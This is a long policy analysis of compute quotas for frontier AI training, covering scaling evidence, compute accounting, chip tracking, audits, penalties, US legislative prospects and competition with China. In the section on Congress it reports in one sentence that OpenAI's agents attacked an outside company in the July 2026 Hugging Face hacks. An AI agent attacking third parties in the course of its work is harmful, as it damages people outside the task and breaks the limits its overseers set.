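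The authors reply that their plan would allow about ten more years of trial and error before superintelligence. They also argue that the government already has the power Krier fears. The president could take control of an AI company under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, or use export controls to block its models. By making research public, Plan A would let everyone see what the government can already see. In the discussion below the reply, one author defends cap-and-trade as the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate compute. The same author concedes that the plan would give governments a larger role than they have today, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to do harm.

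In a permit market, developers settle among themselves who trains, but officials still decide how much training there is, and permits have a price only because officials limit the total. Krier's objection about scarcity rents therefore applies to every quota, and an auction can at most pass the rents to the public. The reply about existing powers is also weaker than it looks because, as a commenter on it observes, a government that took such drastic steps would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. A quota would make this exceptional kind of intervention routine.

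Supporters of quotas have a better answer to the fear of surveillance, at least for ordinary computer users. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an H100 costs about $40,000, so rules for such chips wouldn't reach phones or laptops, and that hundreds of weaker chips are a poor substitute.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Krier says that a pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left the world far worse off, because researchers have learned so much from later models. Plan A accepts this, and would keep scaling up until models were almost too capable to control. One of its authors attributes most of the disagreement to Krier's disbelief in superintelligence. Krier doubts that it must arrive as a single entity with drives of its own, or in a sudden leap, but says his objection isn't about how capable AI can become. Someone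 could share those doubts, expect very powerful AI, and still think a cap on compute is a bad way to prepare for it.

### Five tests for a training quota

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, published the full report behind Fist and colleagues' recommendations in August 2026. The Institute warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and new cures. It also finds mixed evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Anthropic's own measurements showed its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup. Because the dangers are uncertain, the Institute sets five tests for any policy adopted now.

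| A policy should | A training quota |
|---|---|
| Target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm | Covers every run above the threshold, including harmless ones |
| Avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and ideally speed it up | Leaves developers free to run finished models, and may release chips for that purpose |
| Cost little or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely | Delays or prevents useful models as soon as the cap binds |
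| Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage | Can favour careless bidders in an auction, and restrains developers in the countries that adopt it |
| Avoid creating an apparatus that is likely to be misused | Gives officials control over a valuable right, and may protect a few companies from competitors |

A quota clearly passes only the test on the spread of existing AI. Better design would help with some of the others. A threshold that moved with the frontier would spare models far behind the leaders, and a tender that scored bids on safety would reward cautious companies. The cost is harder to avoid. In the earlier comparison with a tax, the authority expected a cut of ten units to cost developers $550 million in total. If the danger was never real, nobody gains from the cut. Money from selling permits doesn't offset the cost, since it only moves from developers to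 the public.

A legislature could reduce that cost by passing the law now but having the cap take effect only once AI had automated an agreed share of AI research. The Institute favours this kind of "if-then" pacing, but through incentives instead of rationing. Officials would need to write the rules for counting compute and allocating permits before the threshold was reached, because they might have only months afterwards.

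The Institute's tests are meant for preparatory measures, and it says the trade-offs would be very different if automated research created serious risks. It also worries that public anger could lead to a cruder policy, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Voters have already passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A training quota would be less crude than a broad ban.

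### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributed the result to voters' frustration with Trump. The next day, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) counted 54 Senate seats for the Democrats and their allies, with two races undecided. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, later put the totals at 56 in the Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives.

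Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets the minority block a vote by prolonging debate. On Wiblin's figures, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, thinks he might have to reconsider on AI, where some proposals have support in both parties.

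Those proposals are much milder than a quota. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the government confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, according to Fist and colleagues. Another bipartisan bill concerns kill switches. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* gives such bills better odds than sweeping ones, and reports that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and about a federal charter for AI companies, similar to the one for banks. Some Democrats want much stricter measures, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause on advanced AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants a ban on superintelligence. Neither proposal would involve selling or awarding the right to continue development.

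Supporters of a quota could try to attach it to a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. An auction might also suit the special procedure for budget bills, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress first authorised spectrum auctions that way in 1993. But the president could still veto a budget bill, and senators can strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A permit scheme meant to slow AI would be an obvious target.

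In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman responds to Plan A by pointing out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, that courts would hear the companies' property claims, and that federal agencies and states have overlapping powers. A training quota would face the same obstacles, even after Congress passed it.

Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hacks of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company, would change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. He expects campaigners to respond to such an incident with the slogan "ban superintelligence". Lawmakers who had just promised voters a ban would find it awkward to auction permits for training larger models. State laws will probably go on setting the standard until Congress acts, according to National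 Law Review.

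## Does a limit on training compute limit dangerous capability?

Every quota scheme assumes that a developer with less training compute will build a less capable model. At any given time, this is mostly true of the largest models, but it becomes less true each year because developers learn to get the same abilities with less compute.

### What more compute buys

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, depended on its training compute, release date and developer. For models of the same age from the same developer, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

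Compute mattered most for the best-performing models. It accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the earliest period studied, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest period. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32% of the differences in score. Models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they turned compute into performance.

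A cap on the largest runs would therefore restrict the large-scale training that has driven progress at the frontier, but a compute threshold is a poor guide to which smaller models are capable. The data also end early in the shift to reinforcement learning, and exam scores don't show how well a model can attack a computer network.

### Reinforcement learning, longer answers and distillation

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the decrease to post-training, which had been a small part of total training compute and brought large gains when developers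 expanded it. A cap set between the two models' compute would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, the more capable model.

Such gains may shrink as developers use more compute for them. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve. If C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, the curve is:

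R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If performance starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80% and B is 1, a model reaches 50% at C_mid, about 75% with ten times that compute, and 79% with a hundred times.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at a point most developers with limited compute don't reach. Its forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and those for coding and planning varied more. It would be rash to base a cap on the expectation that reinforcement learning will soon stop improving models.

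Pre-training still matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pre-training error also perform better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. If the law counted compute from both stages, as California's does, a developer would have to divide its permits between them and would choose the split that produced the most capability.

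A training quota doesn't cover the compute used to run a finished model, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, notes in *The Closing Window* that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. He adds that if dangerous results took a lot of running time, perhaps only large clusters could produce them, and those are easier to monitor. That protection might not last. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, new and difficult tasks are expensive to run at first, but the cost of any fixed capability falls fast.

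Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another (the teacher), weakens the threshold more than the cap. It helps a small model catch up with a large one, but it doesn't by itself take anyone past the teacher. One developer could buy permits for a run of 10^27 FLOP, and others could then train imitations below the threshold without permits. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

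Competitors already follow closely. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, six to seven months behind the closed models in cyber capabilities. Distillation is probably only part of how these competitors keep up.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds. The study covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023. Other estimates are similar. Mertens and colleagues found that progress shared by all developers brought a 7.5-fold gain between their first and last periods, which works out at about 3.5 times a year. Amodei guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

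Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

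The result depends heavily on k. The three Llama families taken separately give 5, 4 and 20 times a year, and the full range is 1 to 50.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much a fixed cap on compute could slow progress. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units a year even if compute had stayed the same. Another jump as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was 1.05 units, would take about two years at the full rate and three and a half with compute frozen. The estimate for frozen compute ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the jump could take anywhere from two to ten years.

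In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) instead measured how quickly later developers match a capability that someone has already reached. For each level of an index of ten benchmarks, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by nearly 60-fold in an average that he weighted by judgement.

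Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which a critic in the comments took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result, but withdrew that objection after Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic still thought the figures were too high, because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and use more compute to answer. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

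Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The figure of 3 leaves out post-training. Ho and colleagues include some of it but exclude distilled models, while Scher includes both. The estimates near 3 and 6 better indicate what the largest run permitted under a quota could achieve, while Scher's figures better indicate how soon models below the threshold could match it. Epoch AI's essay on the drivers of progress gives a guess of a factor of about 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

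### What happens to a cap of 10^27 FLOP

Suppose the law allows runs of up to 10^27 FLOP and never changes the figure.

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10^27 FLOP is worth after two years, at the starting efficiency | Limit that would hold capability constant after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 36 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 100 × 10^27 | 10^25 |

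At the lowest of these rates, the authority would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to hold capability constant. By comparison, the EU's carbon cap falls by a little over 4% of a fixed baseline each year.

After about two years the limit would fall to California's threshold of 10^26, so the threshold would have to fall too. The computing power a dollar buys also grows about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, that cuts the cost of a given capability to just over a quarter each year. A model that costs $70 million to train today would cost less than $80,000 in five years, so the authority would have to police university laboratories. Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower a threshold as efficiency improves, or to raise it if models turn out to be safe or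 the rules start to burden small developers.

If a legislature wanted to slow progress without stopping it, the authority wouldn't know, on present evidence, whether to raise the compute limit each year or lower it, because the answer depends on how fast efficiency is growing. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. If efficiency has grown threefold a year, effective compute (operations multiplied by efficiency) has grown 12-fold. To make each year's progress take two years, the authority would let effective compute grow by the square root of 12, or about 3.5-fold, a year, which would allow it to raise the limit by 15% a year. If efficiency is growing sixfold a year instead, the same goal requires cutting the limit by 18% a year.

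The legislature could write a schedule for lowering the limit into the statute, which would help developers plan, but any error would compound. If the schedule assumed that training efficiency tripled each year and it actually rose sixfold, permitted runs would have eight times the intended effective compute after three years. An agency could instead adjust the limit every year, but it would depend on data from developers, who would gain by understating their progress. It seems better to put the cuts in the statute and let the agency soften them only on published evidence, because developers would have to reveal their efficiency to get relief. A perplexity limit would avoid part of this problem, but only for pre-training.

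The schedule also determines what a multi-year quota is worth. Suppose a developer buys the right to use 10^27 FLOP in each of five years. If training efficiency triples every year, the fifth year's allowance is equivalent to 81 × 10^27 FLOP at the first year's efficiency. The developer would pay well for that right, and the authority would have to buy it back to regain control.

If the authority instead sold a share of the total, and cut the total by two-thirds a year, the developer's allowance would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP by the fifth year. Its best model would be no better than in the first year, so it would bid much less. New Zealand issued fishing quotas in fixed tonnages in 1986, so it had to buy them back to reduce the catch. In 1990 it changed them to shares of a yearly total.

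### The largest run under a total cap

If a quota caps only total compute, one buyer could use every permit to train a single model. Kumar and Manning found that the largest run has usually taken between 10% and 50% of the compute used to train the year's released models. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. Under a total cap of 10^28 FLOP, the largest run would use between 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP at those usual shares, but a sole buyer could use all 10^28. If efficiency triples each year, the tenfold difference between 10^27 and 10^28 equals about two years of efficiency gains.

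A quota scheme aimed at extreme risk therefore also needs a limit on compute per training run, and that limit has to tighten on the same schedule. It would in effect be the same limit for every developer, and it would be the main constraint on the most capable model. The total cap would then mainly determine how many developers could train at that limit, which matters less if most of the danger comes from the single most capable model.

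### Would a quota speed up work on efficiency?

At the illustrative price of $150 million a permit, a method that saves 10^26 FLOP becomes about three times as valuable. Carbon permits offer some evidence of how firms respond. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the EU's carbon market increased low-carbon innovation among regulated firms by as much as 10%. AI developers already compete hard on efficiency, so a price alone might also have a modest effect.

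A narrow quota could also speed up the work by freeing chips for experiments. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 already went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the same pattern at other companies, using data that include the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

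A quota that also covered experiments would have to be very tight to stop developers from finding better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of them. A quarter needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

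The compute that such innovations use has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical one would use 10^24 FLOP in 2028, only 1% of California's threshold. These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute developers used, but researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that some advances don't depend on scale, and that even the strictest controls on compute wouldn't stop progress.

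The best evidence that a cap would slow efficiency gains comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, while the 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

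They then compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. They extrapolate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, developers became more efficient largely by applying a few ideas in ever larger runs, and a cap that stopped runs from growing would also stop much of the improvement in efficiency.

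But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the extrapolation goes up to 10^23. They also didn't test better data or post-training, which may explain much of the recent progress. Epoch AI points out that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than larger runs would. A narrow quota therefore seems more likely to speed up efficiency research than to slow it. Barnett expects that governments would have to restrict some AI research directly to hold back progress for more than a few months.

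Measuring how fast efficiency improves while the size of training runs stays fixed would settle the matter. An authority could require each quota holder to train reference models every year at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP with its latest methods, and have outsiders test the models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the three runs would cost about $8 million. The authority would need to cut the limit steeply if the models kept improving as fast as Ho and colleagues' estimate implies, but could leave it almost unchanged if they barely improved. Developers would have a reason to hold back their best methods from the reference runs, so inspectors would need to compare the methods used there with those used in the real runs.

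## Can a quota be measured and enforced, at home and abroad?

Before an authority can ration training compute, it has to decide which operations count toward a quota. When the EU drafted the AI Act, this decision hardly mattered, because pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, so two people counting in good faith could reach very different totals for the same model.

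### Which operations count

The European Commission (2025) added an annex on training compute to its guidelines for general-purpose models. Developers must count all compute that contributes directly to changing the model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the smaller model's total also includes the compute that went into the original, as Technology's Legal Edge reported.

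The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, prefers a narrower count. Its *Issue Brief* accepts training compute as a stand-in for capability until better measures are ready. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), the Forum would count only the end-to-end training of the model and leave out repeated computations and discarded branches. *Practical Principles* itself argues for nearly the opposite. It would have developers count everything a project used, including teacher models and discarded runs. The main exceptions are open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. Without the exception for safety work, a developer that ran more safety tests would move closer to the threshold.

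The example below applies the three rules to a hypothetical model distilled partly from the same developer's larger teacher model. Amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | *Practical Principles* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Generating synthetic data | – | 1 | 1 |
| Discarded run | – | – | 1 |
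| Training the teacher | – | 4 | 4 |
| Safety tests (0.5) | – | – | – |
| Total | 7.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

The model is below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on the Forum's count and above it on the other two. If the quota covers the whole of any run above the threshold, at the illustrative price of $150 million for 10^26 FLOP, the developer owes nothing on the Forum's count and about $190 million or about $200 million on the others. If the developer had used a public teacher, the total under the *Practical Principles* would have been 9.5 units, and it would have owed nothing on that count either.

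The wider counts suit a threshold better than a cap. If the developer makes five small models from the same teacher, the teacher's 4 × 10^25 FLOP is included in all five totals. That is reasonable if the total is meant to indicate how capable each model might be, but under a cap the developer would use up permits five times for operations it performed once. The authority could avoid this by using the wider count to decide whether a model is above the threshold, then requiring permits only for operations that no earlier permit had covered.

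Even with an agreed rule, the total is an estimate. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, describes two ways to make it, one based on the model's parameters and training tokens and the other on the hardware. A model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens needs 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula. If the developer reports that it used 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed, the hardware method gives 6.2 × 10^25. An auditor then has little reason to doubt either figure, but the second depends on the reported 40%. At 30% it would be 4.7 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10^25, a difference worth about $47 million in permits.

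### From the chip factory to the training run

To check a developer's declaration, an authority needs to know where the chips are. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how Plan A would track them. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell. Data centres that train AI would enter the size of their training runs in a public database and would have to be able to prove what code they were running. The essay compares these rules to American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and keep records. It estimates that Plan A's rules would move the chip industry from about the middle to among the most heavily regulated in the country, and would raise prices by perhaps a few percent.

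Inspectors could start with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Later, the chips could help to show their location by responding to a signal from a computer at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. This is precise enough to distinguish Virginia from Malaysia, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

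A law could require cloud providers to identify any customer that rents more than a certain amount of computing and report how many chip-hours it used. The authority would then compare these reports with the customer's own declaration. This check is weaker for a company such as Google, which trains its models in its own data centres, so the authority would also need an independent measurement, such as electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres in the country would have to disclose both their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

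Before a large training run, the developer would declare its planned size, dates and location, and the authority would reserve the permits. The data centre would meter the run, and the authority would cancel permits as the developer used them. If the permits ran out before the run ended, the developer would have to stop or buy more. An auditor would compare the declaration with the meter readings, the rental records and the finished model.

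Finding undeclared computing is harder. Ordinary computers are a small part of this problem. According to the essay on Plan A, the largest successful training run spread over many locations reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used AI chips. The essay also cites an estimate that a frontier run on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. The greater worry is AI chips that never entered the register or have left it, and large companies that could train models on their many registered chips while claiming to use them for something else.

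### Verified compute allocation disclosures

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed verified compute allocation disclosures, a system for checking what companies do with their registered chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI development short of switching the chips off would need something like it, because a company could evade most limits by doing forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a rule requiring approval before each training run would need an auditor to confirm that none of the company's other chips were doing unapproved training.

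Larsen and Dean describe the system in four steps.

1. The company logs all the computing it uses, in chip-hours. Each entry for research lists who owns the job, the type of chip, the time, the code and datasets, and any other jobs it started. Each entry for answering queries lists the model, the account and the number of tokens, and notes whether the company will train on the results.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sorts the work into categories, partly with AI and partly by hand. Any research that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Idle chips have a category of their own, which takes 7% of the compute in the authors' example.
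3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of its error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as something other than capabilities research. Large projects are more likely to enter the sample.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The authors would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California requires large developers to publish, then move it as soon as possible to a document that carries real legal liability, such as a company's financial reports. They expect chief executives would then check the figures carefully to avoid signing something false.

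If 10% of the supposedly harmless projects are really capabilities research, the random sample of 30 has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one of them. If the share is only 2%, the chance is 45% for a single disclosure but almost 100% over a year of 26 disclosures. These figures assume that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description, which seems optimistic. The sample also cannot include projects missing from the log.

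Larsen and Dean concede that the basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a limit would put companies under strong pressure to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under such pressure, but this is their own estimate, and nobody appears to have tested it inside a working AI company. If the 6% is a share of all a company's compute, a company with a 15% limit on capabilities research could be using 21%, or 40% more than the law allows.

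The weak points are those of any quota. A developer might split one project into several that look small, label research as something else, or use computing that it doesn't report. Larsen and Dean worry most about mislabelled research and outside computing, and think both could occur without anyone intending to deceive. Managers who need more compute for a project have a reason to see it as safety work, and an auditor who disagrees may have no clear definition to point to. A quota on all research compute would avoid some of these disputes and be easier to audit than one on individual training runs.

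### Who pays the auditor

Enforcing a quota depends on auditors who will report bad news about the companies they inspect. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their packages of loans and could go to a competitor if an agency refused the top rating. The penalties for inaccurate ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl also notes that after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its accountants faced a fine of just $745,000.

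The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness. The companies that signed it promised to work with an independent external auditor, but the accord doesn't name the auditors, set technical standards for their work or provide any penalty, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

Under a quota, auditors would have more power over a company's income, so companies would gain more by choosing lenient ones. The authority should therefore assign the auditors itself, rotate them, and pay them from permit revenue. If it sold 30 permits at $150 million each, 1% of the revenue would pay for $45 million of auditing a year. The authority would still have to find people who understood frontier training well enough to question it, and most such people work for the companies.

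### How large a penalty has to be

A fine, like the performance bond in a tender, deters a developer only if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer expects to gain $5 billion from a run for which it has no permits, and the authority has an even chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to deter it. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, and the Commission's full enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, according to PPC Land. If the developer had a turnover of $70 billion, a 3% fine would be $2.1 billion. At even odds, that fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1.05 billion. Even if detection were certain, the developer would still be $2.9 billion better off after paying it. California's maximum fine of $1 million would not change its decision.

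Much of the problem is that a fine lets the developer keep the model. If the authority can also make it withdraw the model before it has earned anything, the developer gains only when the breach stays secret, and the condition becomes:

chance of detection × (gain + penalty) > gain from the breach

The table applies these conditions to the same $5 billion gain. It assumes three years without quotas would cost the developer $6 billion and suspending training would cost it $20 million a day.

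| Sanction | Lowest chance of detection that deters |
|---|---|
| Fine of $2.1 billion | No chance is high enough |
| Fine of $10 billion | 50% |
| Fine of $2.1 billion and withdrawal of the model | 70% |
| The same, and six months' suspension of training | 47% |
| The same fine and withdrawal, and three years without quotas | 38% |

Losing future quotas is a strong penalty because it hurts a developer more as training becomes more valuable. But with only five developers, excluding one weakens the authority's own system by leaving fewer bidders. A government may also hesitate to exclude a company that supplies its armed forces. And a developer that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead wouldn't care much about being excluded from an auction three years later.

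A compulsory suspension can halt a dangerous training run before it finishes, whereas large companies often contest fines in court for years. To enforce a suspension, the authority would need the data centre's cooperation or chips that it could switch off remotely, which Plan A would eventually require. A wrongful suspension would cost an innocent developer billions, so a court would have to be able to review the order within days.

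Very severe penalties are risky when the measurements are uncertain. If auditors can be wrong by 6%, a developer that intended to use its exact quota could be accused of a multibillion-dollar breach. The EU's carbon market separates ordinary shortfalls from fraud. A firm without enough permits at the end of the year pays €100 per missing ton, adjusted for inflation, and must still hand over the missing permits later. A training authority could similarly charge two or three times the market price for a small excess and reserve suspension and exclusion for false declarations.

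No penalty will deter a developer that thinks the prize is worth more than the whole company. In such cases, checks before training starts matter more than punishment afterwards. A data centre operator that refused to start a large job without a valid permit, and faced its own penalty if it started one anyway, could prevent a breach however much the developer hoped to gain.

### The fear of handing over the lead

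Even if the United States enforced its quota perfectly, China could take the lead, as Trump fears. The quota would then have moved the risk abroad, and America would have lost its influence over it. Those who want to slow American AI reply that Chinese companies depend on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

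ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones by release date, and adds about two months because American companies often hold back new models for a while. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation without permission shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

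These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a quota might shorten the American lead. Since 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, each halving of American compute would remove about a quarter of the 13 months. A quota that cut that compute by three quarters would therefore leave a lead of 6.5 months before any copying. If distillation still shortened the lead by 6.5 months, none would remain. If it instead halved whatever lead there was, American companies would remain about three months ahead.

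The second assumption seems more plausible, because a company can't learn from models that don't exist yet, but it is unlikely to hold exactly. Chinese companies would still have everything the Americans had already released, and might copy it more thoroughly with extra time. American companies have also made distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. If copying now contributes little, slowing American companies will do less to slow Chinese ones.

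The ChinaTalk article concludes that limits on compute would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it, so it could regulate without waiting for an agreement. That seems reasonable for a mild quota. But an estimate based on a lead of about a year would not apply to a severe quota that lasted several years, particularly if China obtained many more chips in the meantime.

American developers could also move their training abroad. A quota could cover companies based in the United States wherever they train, and it could require foreign companies to hold permits for any model they sell there. The EU's levy on the carbon in imported steel and cement follows the same principle. Such a rule would give developers little reason to relocate as long as they wanted American customers. It wouldn't cover foreign models that developers used only for their own research or sold only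 in other countries.

### The American rule on foreign data centres

In November 2026 the United States tried to control what companies do with American chips in other countries. Since October 2023 its export rules had barred the sale of the most advanced chips to companies based in China, wherever the chips were going, but hadn't clearly stopped those companies from renting the same chips in a third country. The limits had moved computing across the border. As demand for the chips fell in China, it rose in nearby countries, where data centres sold computing to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

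The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or face limits on future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see.

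The bureau sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's rated speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. At 10^15 operations a second each, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The limit therefore covers clusters much too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. It also applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

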